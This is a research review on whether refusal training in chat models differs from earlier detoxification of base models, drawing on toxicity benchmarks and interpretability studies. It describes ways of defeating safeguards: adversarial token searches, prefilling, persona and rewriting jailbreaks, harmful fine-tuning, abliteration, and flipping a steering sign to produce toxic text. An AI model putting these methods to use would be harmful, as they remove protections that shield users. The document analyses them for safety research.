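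Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on openings from *DecodingTrust*. Tuning lowered the toxicity probability of Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 63% after toxic openings and from 20% to 2.6% after non-toxic ones. It lowered that of Mistral 7B from 99.5% to 79% after toxic openings and from 22% to 4.7% after non-toxic ones.

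A difference in counting could explain most of the gap between the 63% and the 3.2% that Kini and colleagues measured on the same Llama model. If 3.2% of responses are toxic, up to 56% of openings would produce at least one toxic response in 25 attempts. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define their measure loosely, at one point describing it as an average score.

That ambiguity also prevents a useful test of continuity, because it leaves unclear whether tuning reduced toxicity more after toxic openings or after non-toxic ones. If the figures for Llama are shares of single responses, tuning lowered the log-odds of toxic text by 3.8 after toxic openings and 2.3 after non-toxic ones. If they are shares of openings with at least one toxic response in 25, the reductions are about 1.6 and 2.2.

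Less obvious hostility may be harder for these models to handle. ToxiGen is a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements, many of which disparage minorities without slurs or swearing. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that between 34% and 40% of responses to ToxiGen prompts from four instruction-tuned models were toxic. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 39.5%, compared with 3.2% on the openly abusive openings. The two studies may not count toxicity in the same way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The model did worse when the harm was harder to recognise, which fits the view that refusal-trained models fail differently from earlier detoxified ones.

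In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) detoxified GPT-2 with DExperts and found that 100% of its continuations were non-toxic on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen. However, they scored the text with Perspective API, which often misses prejudice expressed in polite language.

### Searching for tokens that break a chat model

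All these tests used prompts that people or models had written in ordinary language. The 2019 attack used a search to find trigger tokens instead. GPT-2 had no refusals to get past, so the attacker could search directly for tokens that made it produce racist text.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried the text-search attacks then available on chat models and found that they could not reliably produce harmful output. They also constructed cases in which they knew from brute-force search that a successful input existed, and the attacks usually failed to find it. Because the attacks were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one, their failure on chat models, after working on base models, is not good evidence for a break.

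The attacks worked much better on models that accept images. Small changes to the pixels could make such a model produce almost any harmful text the attacker chose. Unlike a token, a pixel can change gradually in the direction the gradient indicates. This result suggests continuity with the early detoxification failures, because the model could still produce the harmful output once the attacker had finer control over the context.

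Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a stronger token search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their main attack adds tokens to a harmful request, searching for those that make the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search optimizes only for this opening, and the model supplies the harmful details as it continues.

Each account explains part of this attack. A search needs to aim for agreement only if the model might otherwise refuse, and GPT-2 was not trained to refuse. Once the reply has begun, the attack relies on the model continuing its own text consistently, as a base model does. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply helps explain why an agreeing start is often enough.

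Zou and colleagues also tested an objective much closer to the one from 2019, in which the search had to make the model produce a particular harmful sentence. It succeeded for nearly nine in ten sentences on Vicuna, an open chat model, and for more than half on Llama-2-7B-Chat. This is clearer evidence of continuity than the main attack, because the old objective still worked on chat models when the search was strong enough. It suggests that earlier attempts failed largely because their searches were too weak.

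The DExperts formula that Surana and colleagues tested is designed to steer a model away from toxic text. Someone who controls how the model picks its tokens could reverse the sign of α in the formula to steer the model towards toxic text instead, without any search.

### Do the same prompts defeat every model?

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce highly toxic text. All those models were trained on large amounts of web text, in which abuse often follows similar wording. If jailbreaks have the same cause, models trained on the same text should tend to fail on the same jailbreaks.

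*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak failures across 150 models with a billion parameters each. The researchers started with three base models for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models differed only in the random seed that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data. The researchers then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

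| What two models have in common | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same training text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

When two models shared a base model, the best of 91 attack templates on one was also the best on the other 67% of the time, compared with only 27% when the models shared just the training text. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, so tiny numerical differences during pretraining can change which jailbreaks work later.

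The near-perfect correlation between models with the same base supports one part of the continuity argument, that pretraining leaves weaknesses safety training does not remove. The small effect of the training text is harder to reconcile with the argument. If a jailbreak works because harmful text is the likely continuation on the web, two models trained on the same text should respond similarly to it. The training text had a larger effect on how often models failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between them.

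The study's title makes the contrast with 2020 sound greater than it is. A correlation of 0.779 between models with different training text is still high. Nearly all the models refused the plainest requests and complied when the strongest templates were used. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model with a different base and different training text. The 327 openings include only failures the 2020 models shared, so they can't show how much those models differed on other openings.

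Models may also differ in how they respond to toxic openings. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each on a LLaMA model and an OLMo model. The opening that most often drew toxic text from LLaMA did so in 27 runs, compared with 3 on OLMo. The two models have different designs and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance in pretraining.

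A fairer test would have Chang and colleagues' base models continue each opening, measure the toxicity of the continuations, and compare the results across separate pretraining runs. If the two failures have a common cause, the runs should differ about as much on toxic openings as they do on jailbreaks. A base model's tendency to continue a jailbreak with harmful text should also predict whether its safety-trained version complies with it. If the runs agree almost perfectly on toxic openings, the differences on jailbreaks probably come from how each model learned to recognise requests it should refuse.

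The study's automatic judge missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggested about 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed the same difference between shared and separate pretraining runs. The models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated such an experiment at the scale of a commercial chat model.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Fable 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but that its successor, Fable 5.1, lost most of the improvement. The models were also weakest on different kinds of request. Anthropic changed more than the random seed between these versions, so the cause of the differences is unclear, but a jailbreak that fails on one version may well work on the next.

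## Whether training removes a behaviour or routes around it

The tests so far used only models' output. A model that stops swearing may have lost the ability or only stopped using it, and its ordinary output looks the same either way. Researchers have therefore also compared models' weights and activations before and after training.

The continuity argument holds only if the model can still produce harmful output after training. That alone would not settle the dispute, because a model that refuses a request after judging it harmful also keeps the ability to answer. The two accounts differ on what stops the model from using that ability and whether a change of context can bring it back.

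### Where GPT-2's toxic words come from

Lee and colleagues did the most detailed work on detoxification, using GPT-2 medium. For each token, this model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the *residual stream*, and each of its 24 layers adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a *key vector* k and a *value vector* v. If x is the residual stream that reaches the neurons, together they add

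Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

to it. The function σ turns the match between x and a key into an activation, which is large for a good match and close to zero for a poor one. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron acts, and the value vector determines which words it then makes more or less probable.

To find neurons that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They used 561,808 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of a held-out set correctly. Such a probe amounts to a direction in activation space, and the researchers kept the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Several of these promote swearwords. Another promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", which a filter for swearwords would miss.

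These directions affect the output. GPT-2's continuations of 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting a single toxic value vector lowered it to 0.305.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Next, the researchers detoxified the model with DPO, which needs pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and GPT-2's most likely continuations as the preferred texts. To produce the rejected texts, they ran PPLM in reverse, steering GPT-2 towards abuse. This gave 24,576 pairs, although the model stopped improving after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

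Lee and colleagues found that training hardly changed the model's weights. They measured the change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, scored above 0.99 against its original version. A cosine of 0.99 would still allow a vector to change by about 14% of its length, but the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 for nearly all the weights.

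The toxic neurons were still there after training but were less active. Training had shifted the residual stream in a consistent direction, away from the regions where it matches those neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues call this shift an *offset*. It comes from tiny changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has an activation slightly below zero, so a change to its value vector enters the residual stream with its sign reversed. Each contribution is negligible, but together they shift the stream enough to make the toxic neurons less active.

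A shift that varies little from prompt to prompt is what we would expect from the log-odds argument for continuity. Such a shift also leaves the model able to produce abusive words. For one prompt ending in "full of", GPT-2's most likely next token was a swearword, and after DPO it was still the third most likely.

Lee and colleagues then undid the detoxification by hand. They took the seven neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten, so the same input activated these neurons much more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its value before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the edit.

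They suggest that the KL penalty built into DPO kept the weights close to their starting values. A very low learning rate and a short training run might have done the same. Earlier work on artificial tasks, which used no KL penalty, had found that fine-tuning adds a localised "wrapper" in the late layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, also calls safety fine-tuning a "wrapper", citing an argument that it suppresses abilities without removing them. GPT-2's offset was spread over many layers, so "wrapper" describes the effect of DPO better than the location of its changes.

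### A correction from four models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction. The version revised in 2025 covers GPT-2 medium and three newer base models, all trained on the same set of preference pairs.

They used *activation patching*, setting chosen neurons in the untreated model to their average activation after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged. If lower activation in toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. The scores in the table come from a different classifier than the first study's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

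| Model | Untreated | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in activation across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into four groups, based on whether their value vectors point towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activation of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised the activation of those that point away from it.

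Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This is less surprising given that the groups include only neurons whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which were slightly more than half of all neurons. The others moved toward it, and leaving them out probably explains why patching sometimes beat DPO.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each one's activation by 1%, up or down depending on its orientation. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, with a small loss in text quality. Many tiny shifts are therefore enough to produce the effect.

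Much of the first account still holds. DPO barely changes the weights, the neurons that promote abuse remain, and the model avoids abuse through a shift spread across its layers. However, the account's claim that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons does not hold. Turning up seven of them was enough to bring toxicity back, but this does not show that DPO lowered toxicity by turning them down. The first study also did not test whether the same tenfold scaling would also raise the toxicity of untreated GPT-2. The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 may be partly due to the choice of seven neurons and a factor of ten.

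Later work also suggests that toxicity is spread across the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for erasing dangerous knowledge worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and responds by training several layers at once.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked", so that a small disruption anywhere in the model could reactivate them. When they patched the neurons whose contribution had moved towards toxicity during DPO, toxicity rose in all four models. But they patched the untreated models, so the claim about reactivating harm after DPO is still a conjecture. They also acknowledge that toxicity may not be a single direction. When they used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons reduced one kind of toxicity and increased another, and the neurons no longer fit cleanly into the four groups.

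### From edited weights to prompts

These results do not yet explain jailbreaks. Both studies started from base models and trained them on toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Neither study gave its models requests, and the training data contained no refusals. Lee and colleagues also restored toxicity by editing weights. A user can only supply text, which may not be able to produce the same activations as a weight edit.

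There is now some evidence that a prompt can bring back toxic behaviour after detoxification. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues attacked detoxified versions of GPT-2 and of Gemma 2B, a small base model. One attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a prefix that makes the detoxified model's activations resemble those of the original. They report that DPO and the other existing methods they tested failed against such attacks. However, the attacker needs the weights of both models, so this is still far from what an ordinary user can do.

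They also fine-tuned the detoxified models on as few as ten toxic examples, or on 1,000 harmless ones, and again report that existing methods failed. Their own method held up better. It trains the model until a classifier can no longer detect from the model's activations whether a continuation is toxic, and it changes the neurons that encode toxicity much more than DPO does. Routing around a behaviour therefore seems to result from particular training methods rather than from training in general. The researchers tested the method on toxic continuations, so it may not have the same effect on answers to harmful requests.

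### How a detoxified model uses its prompt

If detoxification only routes around toxicity, a hostile prompt might still influence the model much as it did before. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, measured this influence in two small chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on dialogues in which people argue against hateful statements, and trained another by reinforcement learning with rewards from a hate-speech classifier.

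On 5,549 hostile openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic replies from RedPajama fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. For Falcon, it fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with either method. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much each prompt token contributed to each reply token.

Reinforcement learning left the prompt's influence on the reply almost unchanged. A few prompt tokens still had most of the influence over the reply's first words. Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly, perhaps because a reply that argues with a statement has to draw on all of it. So two treatments with similar toxicity scores can have quite different effects on how a model uses its prompt. The reinforcement learning result fits the idea that training routes around a behaviour rather than removing it.

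This is weak support, though. Scalena and colleagues scaled the contributions to add up to one, so their measure captures how evenly influence is spread over the prompt, not its overall strength. The study is also short and preliminary, and they had not yet checked whether the influential tokens were related to toxic words in the reply.

### The first tokens of a refusal

Qi and colleagues found that chat models trained to refuse differ from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They measured this difference as the KL divergence at each token position and found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

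So if someone gets the model past its opening words, it should readily give the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by *prefilling*, or writing the start of the model's answer for it. Anyone can do this with an open model, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer, before and after some extra training.

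| Tokens of harmful answer supplied | Original chat model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The extra training used 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. Ordinary training includes almost nothing like this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. RLHF scores only the answers a model produces itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

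After the extra training, the chat model also differed more from its base version at later positions. Zou and colleagues' token search succeeded on 19.0% of their own set of harmful requests, down from 65.6%, and the model was still almost as helpful on ordinary tasks. The shallowness in the output therefore came from what the training data left out.

The prefilling results suggest that the base model's behaviour survives training, since a chat model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it as a base model would. But the original model kept some protection beyond the opening words, though it was weaker there. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the model still failed to give a harmful answer 43% of the time, and the attack's success rate hardly rose after the first 20 tokens.

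It is unclear whether detoxified models have the same weakness. Lee et al. and Yang et al. averaged activations over 20 generated tokens, so their results cannot show whether DPO affected the first few more than the rest.

### Why refusal training favours the opening

Two papers attribute the concentration in early tokens to how training works. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* notes that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has been started. The later tokens of a training refusal are therefore easy to predict, so they produce small gradients and change the weights very little. The proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the Llama models tested, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, which supports a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through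 The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow refusals to gradients that are concentrated on early tokens and shrink along the response.

The first of these papers also found that inserting a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. The attacker has to control part of the output, as in prefilling, but the result suggests that a model needs to be able to abandon a harmful answer at any point, not only refuse at the start.

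The depth of the effect also varies with the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. Even the baseline had a substantial effect well past the opening, since a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms.

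### How easily fine-tuning undoes a refusal

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate reached 22.4% after two of the six training steps and 76.4% after four. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's probabilities also changed most.

To test whether those tokens mattered, they repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values but left later tokens much freer to change. The harmful examples raised the success rate to 88.9% without the penalty and only 4.6% with it. On Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. This is much stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because constraining the opening tokens changed the outcome.

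Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. When the same Llama model was fine-tuned to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the penalty on early changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models for safety using probes on their activations, then fine-tuned them on 400 conversations. The fine-tuning undid the safety training, even when all 400 conversations were benign.

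Refusal, like detoxification, is therefore easy to reverse by changing the weights. The prefilling experiments show that refusal can also be reversed without changing the weights or running a search, provided the attacker controls the start of the answer. The GPT-2 studies included no such reversal.

### Three ways to undo refusal training

If refusal training only masked a base model's behaviour, different ways of undoing it might be expected to uncover much the same model. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways on the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the researchers supplied only the requests and another model rewarded harmful answers. The third, *abliteration*, edits the weights directly, without training, so that the model can no longer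 write along an internal direction associated with refusal.

All three produced models that scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness when given harmful requests directly. The researchers then asked the models whether such requests broke safety policy, told them to reflect on safety before answering, and tried to restore the original refusal direction.

| Method | Recognised harmful requests | Harmfulness before and after reflection | Restoring the refusal direction |
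|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | About as well as before | Qwen 5.0 to 1.0, Llama 5.0 to 2.7 | Partly restored refusals |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Much less well | Qwen 4.8 to 4.1, Llama 4.9 to 2.5 | Had no effect |
| Abliteration | Less well in Qwen, nearly as before in Llama | Moderate fall in Qwen, larger in Llama | Largely restored refusals |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers affected refusal in roughly the same way that DPO affected toxicity in GPT-2. The models could still identify harmful requests, and often refused when told to think about safety, but by default they no longer acted on this knowledge. Training toward or away from harmful output can apparently leave an ability intact but stop the model from using it.

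Kabir and Tiganj describe the supervised models as barely sensitive to reflection, which is true of Qwen, but the supervised Llama model improved about as much as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also did severe general damage to Llama, whose score on a school mathematics test fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so the loss of safety judgement may be part of a wider collapse. The researchers did not match the learning rates or the number of updates, or repeat the training runs. Each method also changes the model in its own way, so the differences do not rule out the possibility that all three methods removed a mask.

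*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that models without safety training did not represent harmful and harmless content in separate regions of their activations. One "uncensored" model, whose developers had apparently trained the refusals away, still had this separation. If the claim holds up, refusal training builds this internal distinction as well as making some answers less likely. The GPT-2 studies report nothing comparable, since their probe found a toxic direction before any detoxification.

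A model's behaviour can change a lot while its internals change little. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), continued harmful fine-tuning raised a model's harmfulness score from 12 to 59 while its internal representations stayed about the same distance from the original model's. Learning a harmless task moved the representations further. GPT-2's nearly unchanged weights are therefore weak evidence that its training was superficial, unless combined with the other findings, such as the surviving toxic neurons.

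### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Some jailbreaks tell a chat model to play a character with no scruples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a link between such prompts and the text that base models learn from. They were studying why fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one field makes it malicious in others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

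The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base version as that model processed pretraining text. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad fine-tuning and tested each one by activation steering. They call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona".

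Some of the evidence about this feature is correlational. In web text from GPT-2's training data, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chat logs, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, the answers they produced and passages that users had flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues also compared its peak activity on jailbreaks collected online and on ordinary instructions. The peak was higher for a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than for a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than for a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

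Steering provided causal evidence on a different question, whether the feature affects how malicious a model's answers are. Adding the feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it answer harmless questions like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from models that bad fine-tuning had made malicious made them less malicious. The feature can therefore produce malicious answers, and it contributes to those that follow bad fine-tuning.

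These experiments do not establish that persona jailbreaks succeed because they activate the feature. The feature may only track whether a prompt describes a nasty character, while something else determines whether the model complies. A direct test would subtract the feature during a persona jailbreak and check whether the refusals return. Even if they did, the feature would explain only persona jailbreaks, since it is much less active on other kinds. For persona jailbreaks, the finding favours continuity because it ties them to something the model learned from hostile characters in ordinary text.

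The study also has some evidence on whether safety training removes such a persona. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse on the same bad examples. It became about as malicious as the ordinary version, so safety training had evidently not removed what the examples drew on. When they used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more malicious than the ordinary one, so the protection depended on the training method.

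After fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers, further fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of them. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced malicious answers to 0.5%, but afterwards the toxic persona feature was still more active than it had been before the insecure-code training.

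## Whether a model judges the request or the text it is writing

A chat model could refuse a request because it has judged the request harmful, or because an apology is the most likely text after similar wording. The output can look the same in both cases. The claim that refusal training was a break from detoxification depends on models making this judgement, so researchers have looked for it in the activations of chat models.

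### How to find a direction

Most of this work uses the *difference of means*. Researchers collect one set of prompts with some property, such as being harmful, and another set without it. They run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream h at one chosen layer and one chosen token. Then they subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

v = (mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts) / (length of that difference)

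For a new prompt with activations h, the dot product h · v measures how far h lies along the direction v. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to h, which is called steering, or by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, which is called ablation and removes the component along v. Abliteration, the weight edit that Kabir and Tiganj used, makes the ablation permanent.

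The method picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are curt commands and the harmless ones are chatty questions, v will partly measure chattiness. The choice of token also matters, because in these models the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of many open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They read these activations at the template tokens between the user's request and the answer. Ablating the direction that separated the two kinds of request made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper also reports that the nonsense strings from token searches like that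 of Zou and colleagues weaken the activations along this direction.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal was an overstatement. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a different direction for each. Still, steering the model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

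None of this settles whether the models judge requests. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts can't distinguish a signal for harm from a signal for an upcoming refusal.

### A separate signal for harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using the models' mistakes, in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, so they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later.

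At the end of the instruction, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that it went on to answer were close to those it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were close to those it answered. At the end of the prompt, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so harmful requests it was about to answer were close to the harmless ones.

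A difference of means at the end of the instruction gives a *harmfulness direction*, and one at the end of the prompt gives a *refusal direction*. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model assesses a request, not only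 whether it is willing to answer.

In the same test, the refusal direction apparently promoted words that sound like refusing, whatever they mean in context. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the request is for a bomb and the model correctly answers "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful. Adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which here means that the request is harmless. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a true refusal would decline the question altogether. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work more shallowly, by directly producing refusal words.

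That concession supports the continuity argument, because the last step before a refusal then looks a lot like making certain words more probable. But the harmfulness direction can trigger that step and also changes the model's answer about harm, which is hard to explain if refusal is only a matter of which words are likely.

Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal. But Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers made models much worse at recognising harmful requests when asked. Both findings could be right if the signal remains inside the model but no longer determines how it answers questions about a request. The two groups also used different models and training data.

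The signal is also still present in many jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested the detector on disguised requests that the model had not refused. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text.

### How far jailbreaks hide the harm

Earlier work partly conflicts with this. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four open chat models. To find their harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each request into a harmless one with most of the same words, which controls well for style. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the prompt.

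The size of the drop in the signal didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. On Qwen1.5 14B, a prompt casting the model as an evil confidant worked for 97% of requests but seemed to lower the signal comparatively little. Burying the request among poetry exercises worked for only 30% on the same model, although it was one of the two methods that tended to lower the signal most.

Ball and colleagues measured activations at the template's end-of-instruction marker. If Zhao and colleagues are right, activations there mostly reflect the coming refusal, so Ball and colleagues may have measured a loss of refusal and described it as a loss of perceived harm. They were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. The drops were smaller in all but one model, though the conclusions stayed much the same.

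They also found that different jailbreaks have something in common. For each kind, they computed the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted it while the model processed other kinds of jailbreaks that had previously worked. On average, no more than 14% still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. This held across both of Wei and colleagues' categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The common element may be only the loss of the refusal signal, which most successful jailbreaks probably cause.

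### Three disguises

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals under three attacks: giving the model a persona that ignores its rules, having a second language model rewrite the request until the target answers, and hiding the request in computer code. The table summarises the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the harm signal read at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the answer.

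| Prompt | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | None | None |
| Harmful, undisguised | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewritten | Below the harmless level | Present | Strong |
| Hidden in code | Almost none | Almost none | Moderate |

The persona attack stops the model from refusing a request that it still recognizes as harmful. Rewriting the request instead changes how harmful the model judges it to be. Chua and colleagues think the rewritten requests resemble educational questions, which would explain why the model rates them as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. With code, the model seems not to detect the harm when it reads the request.

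If this is right, people who disagree about the cause of jailbreaks have been talking about several different failures. I would not rely too heavily on the table, though.

The model answers the rewritten requests even though the refusal signal is still present, which should not happen if that signal controls refusal. Chua and colleagues don't explain this. The signals also distinguish persona prompts from rewritten ones less clearly on Qwen-2.5-7B, where both kinds score moderate to high on both signals. The researchers took their harmful prompts from a standard test set and their harmless ones from ordinary chat, so part of the "harm" signal may reflect style, which rewriting and code both change.

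### Recognising harm during the answer

For the last column of the table, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of an answer. They obtained harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction, then compared these with harmless answers to find a harmfulness direction for text the model is writing. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the signal along this direction was as strong as for undisguised harmful requests. Under the rewriting attack, the model represented its own answer as harmful but not the request, and it kept writing.

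Chua and colleagues conclude that recognition comes too late to change the model's response, but their experiment doesn't test timing. Their conclusion fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens. The model may instead never have learned to stop halfway through an answer.

PPLM read toxicity from GPT-2's activations as it wrote, and Lee and colleagues' probe also found a toxic direction there. So a base model can represent a text as abusive and still continue it. Much the same is true of a chat model partway through a harmful answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that when an attacker had begun the answer for a small chat model, a detector could still pick up the harm signal perfectly, but adding the signal back made the model refuse many harmless requests too.

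### Tying recognition to refusal

The method that gives *HARC* its name trains a model so that the two signals rise together. On a harmful prompt, the training adds a penalty whenever either signal is below a set margin m:

max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

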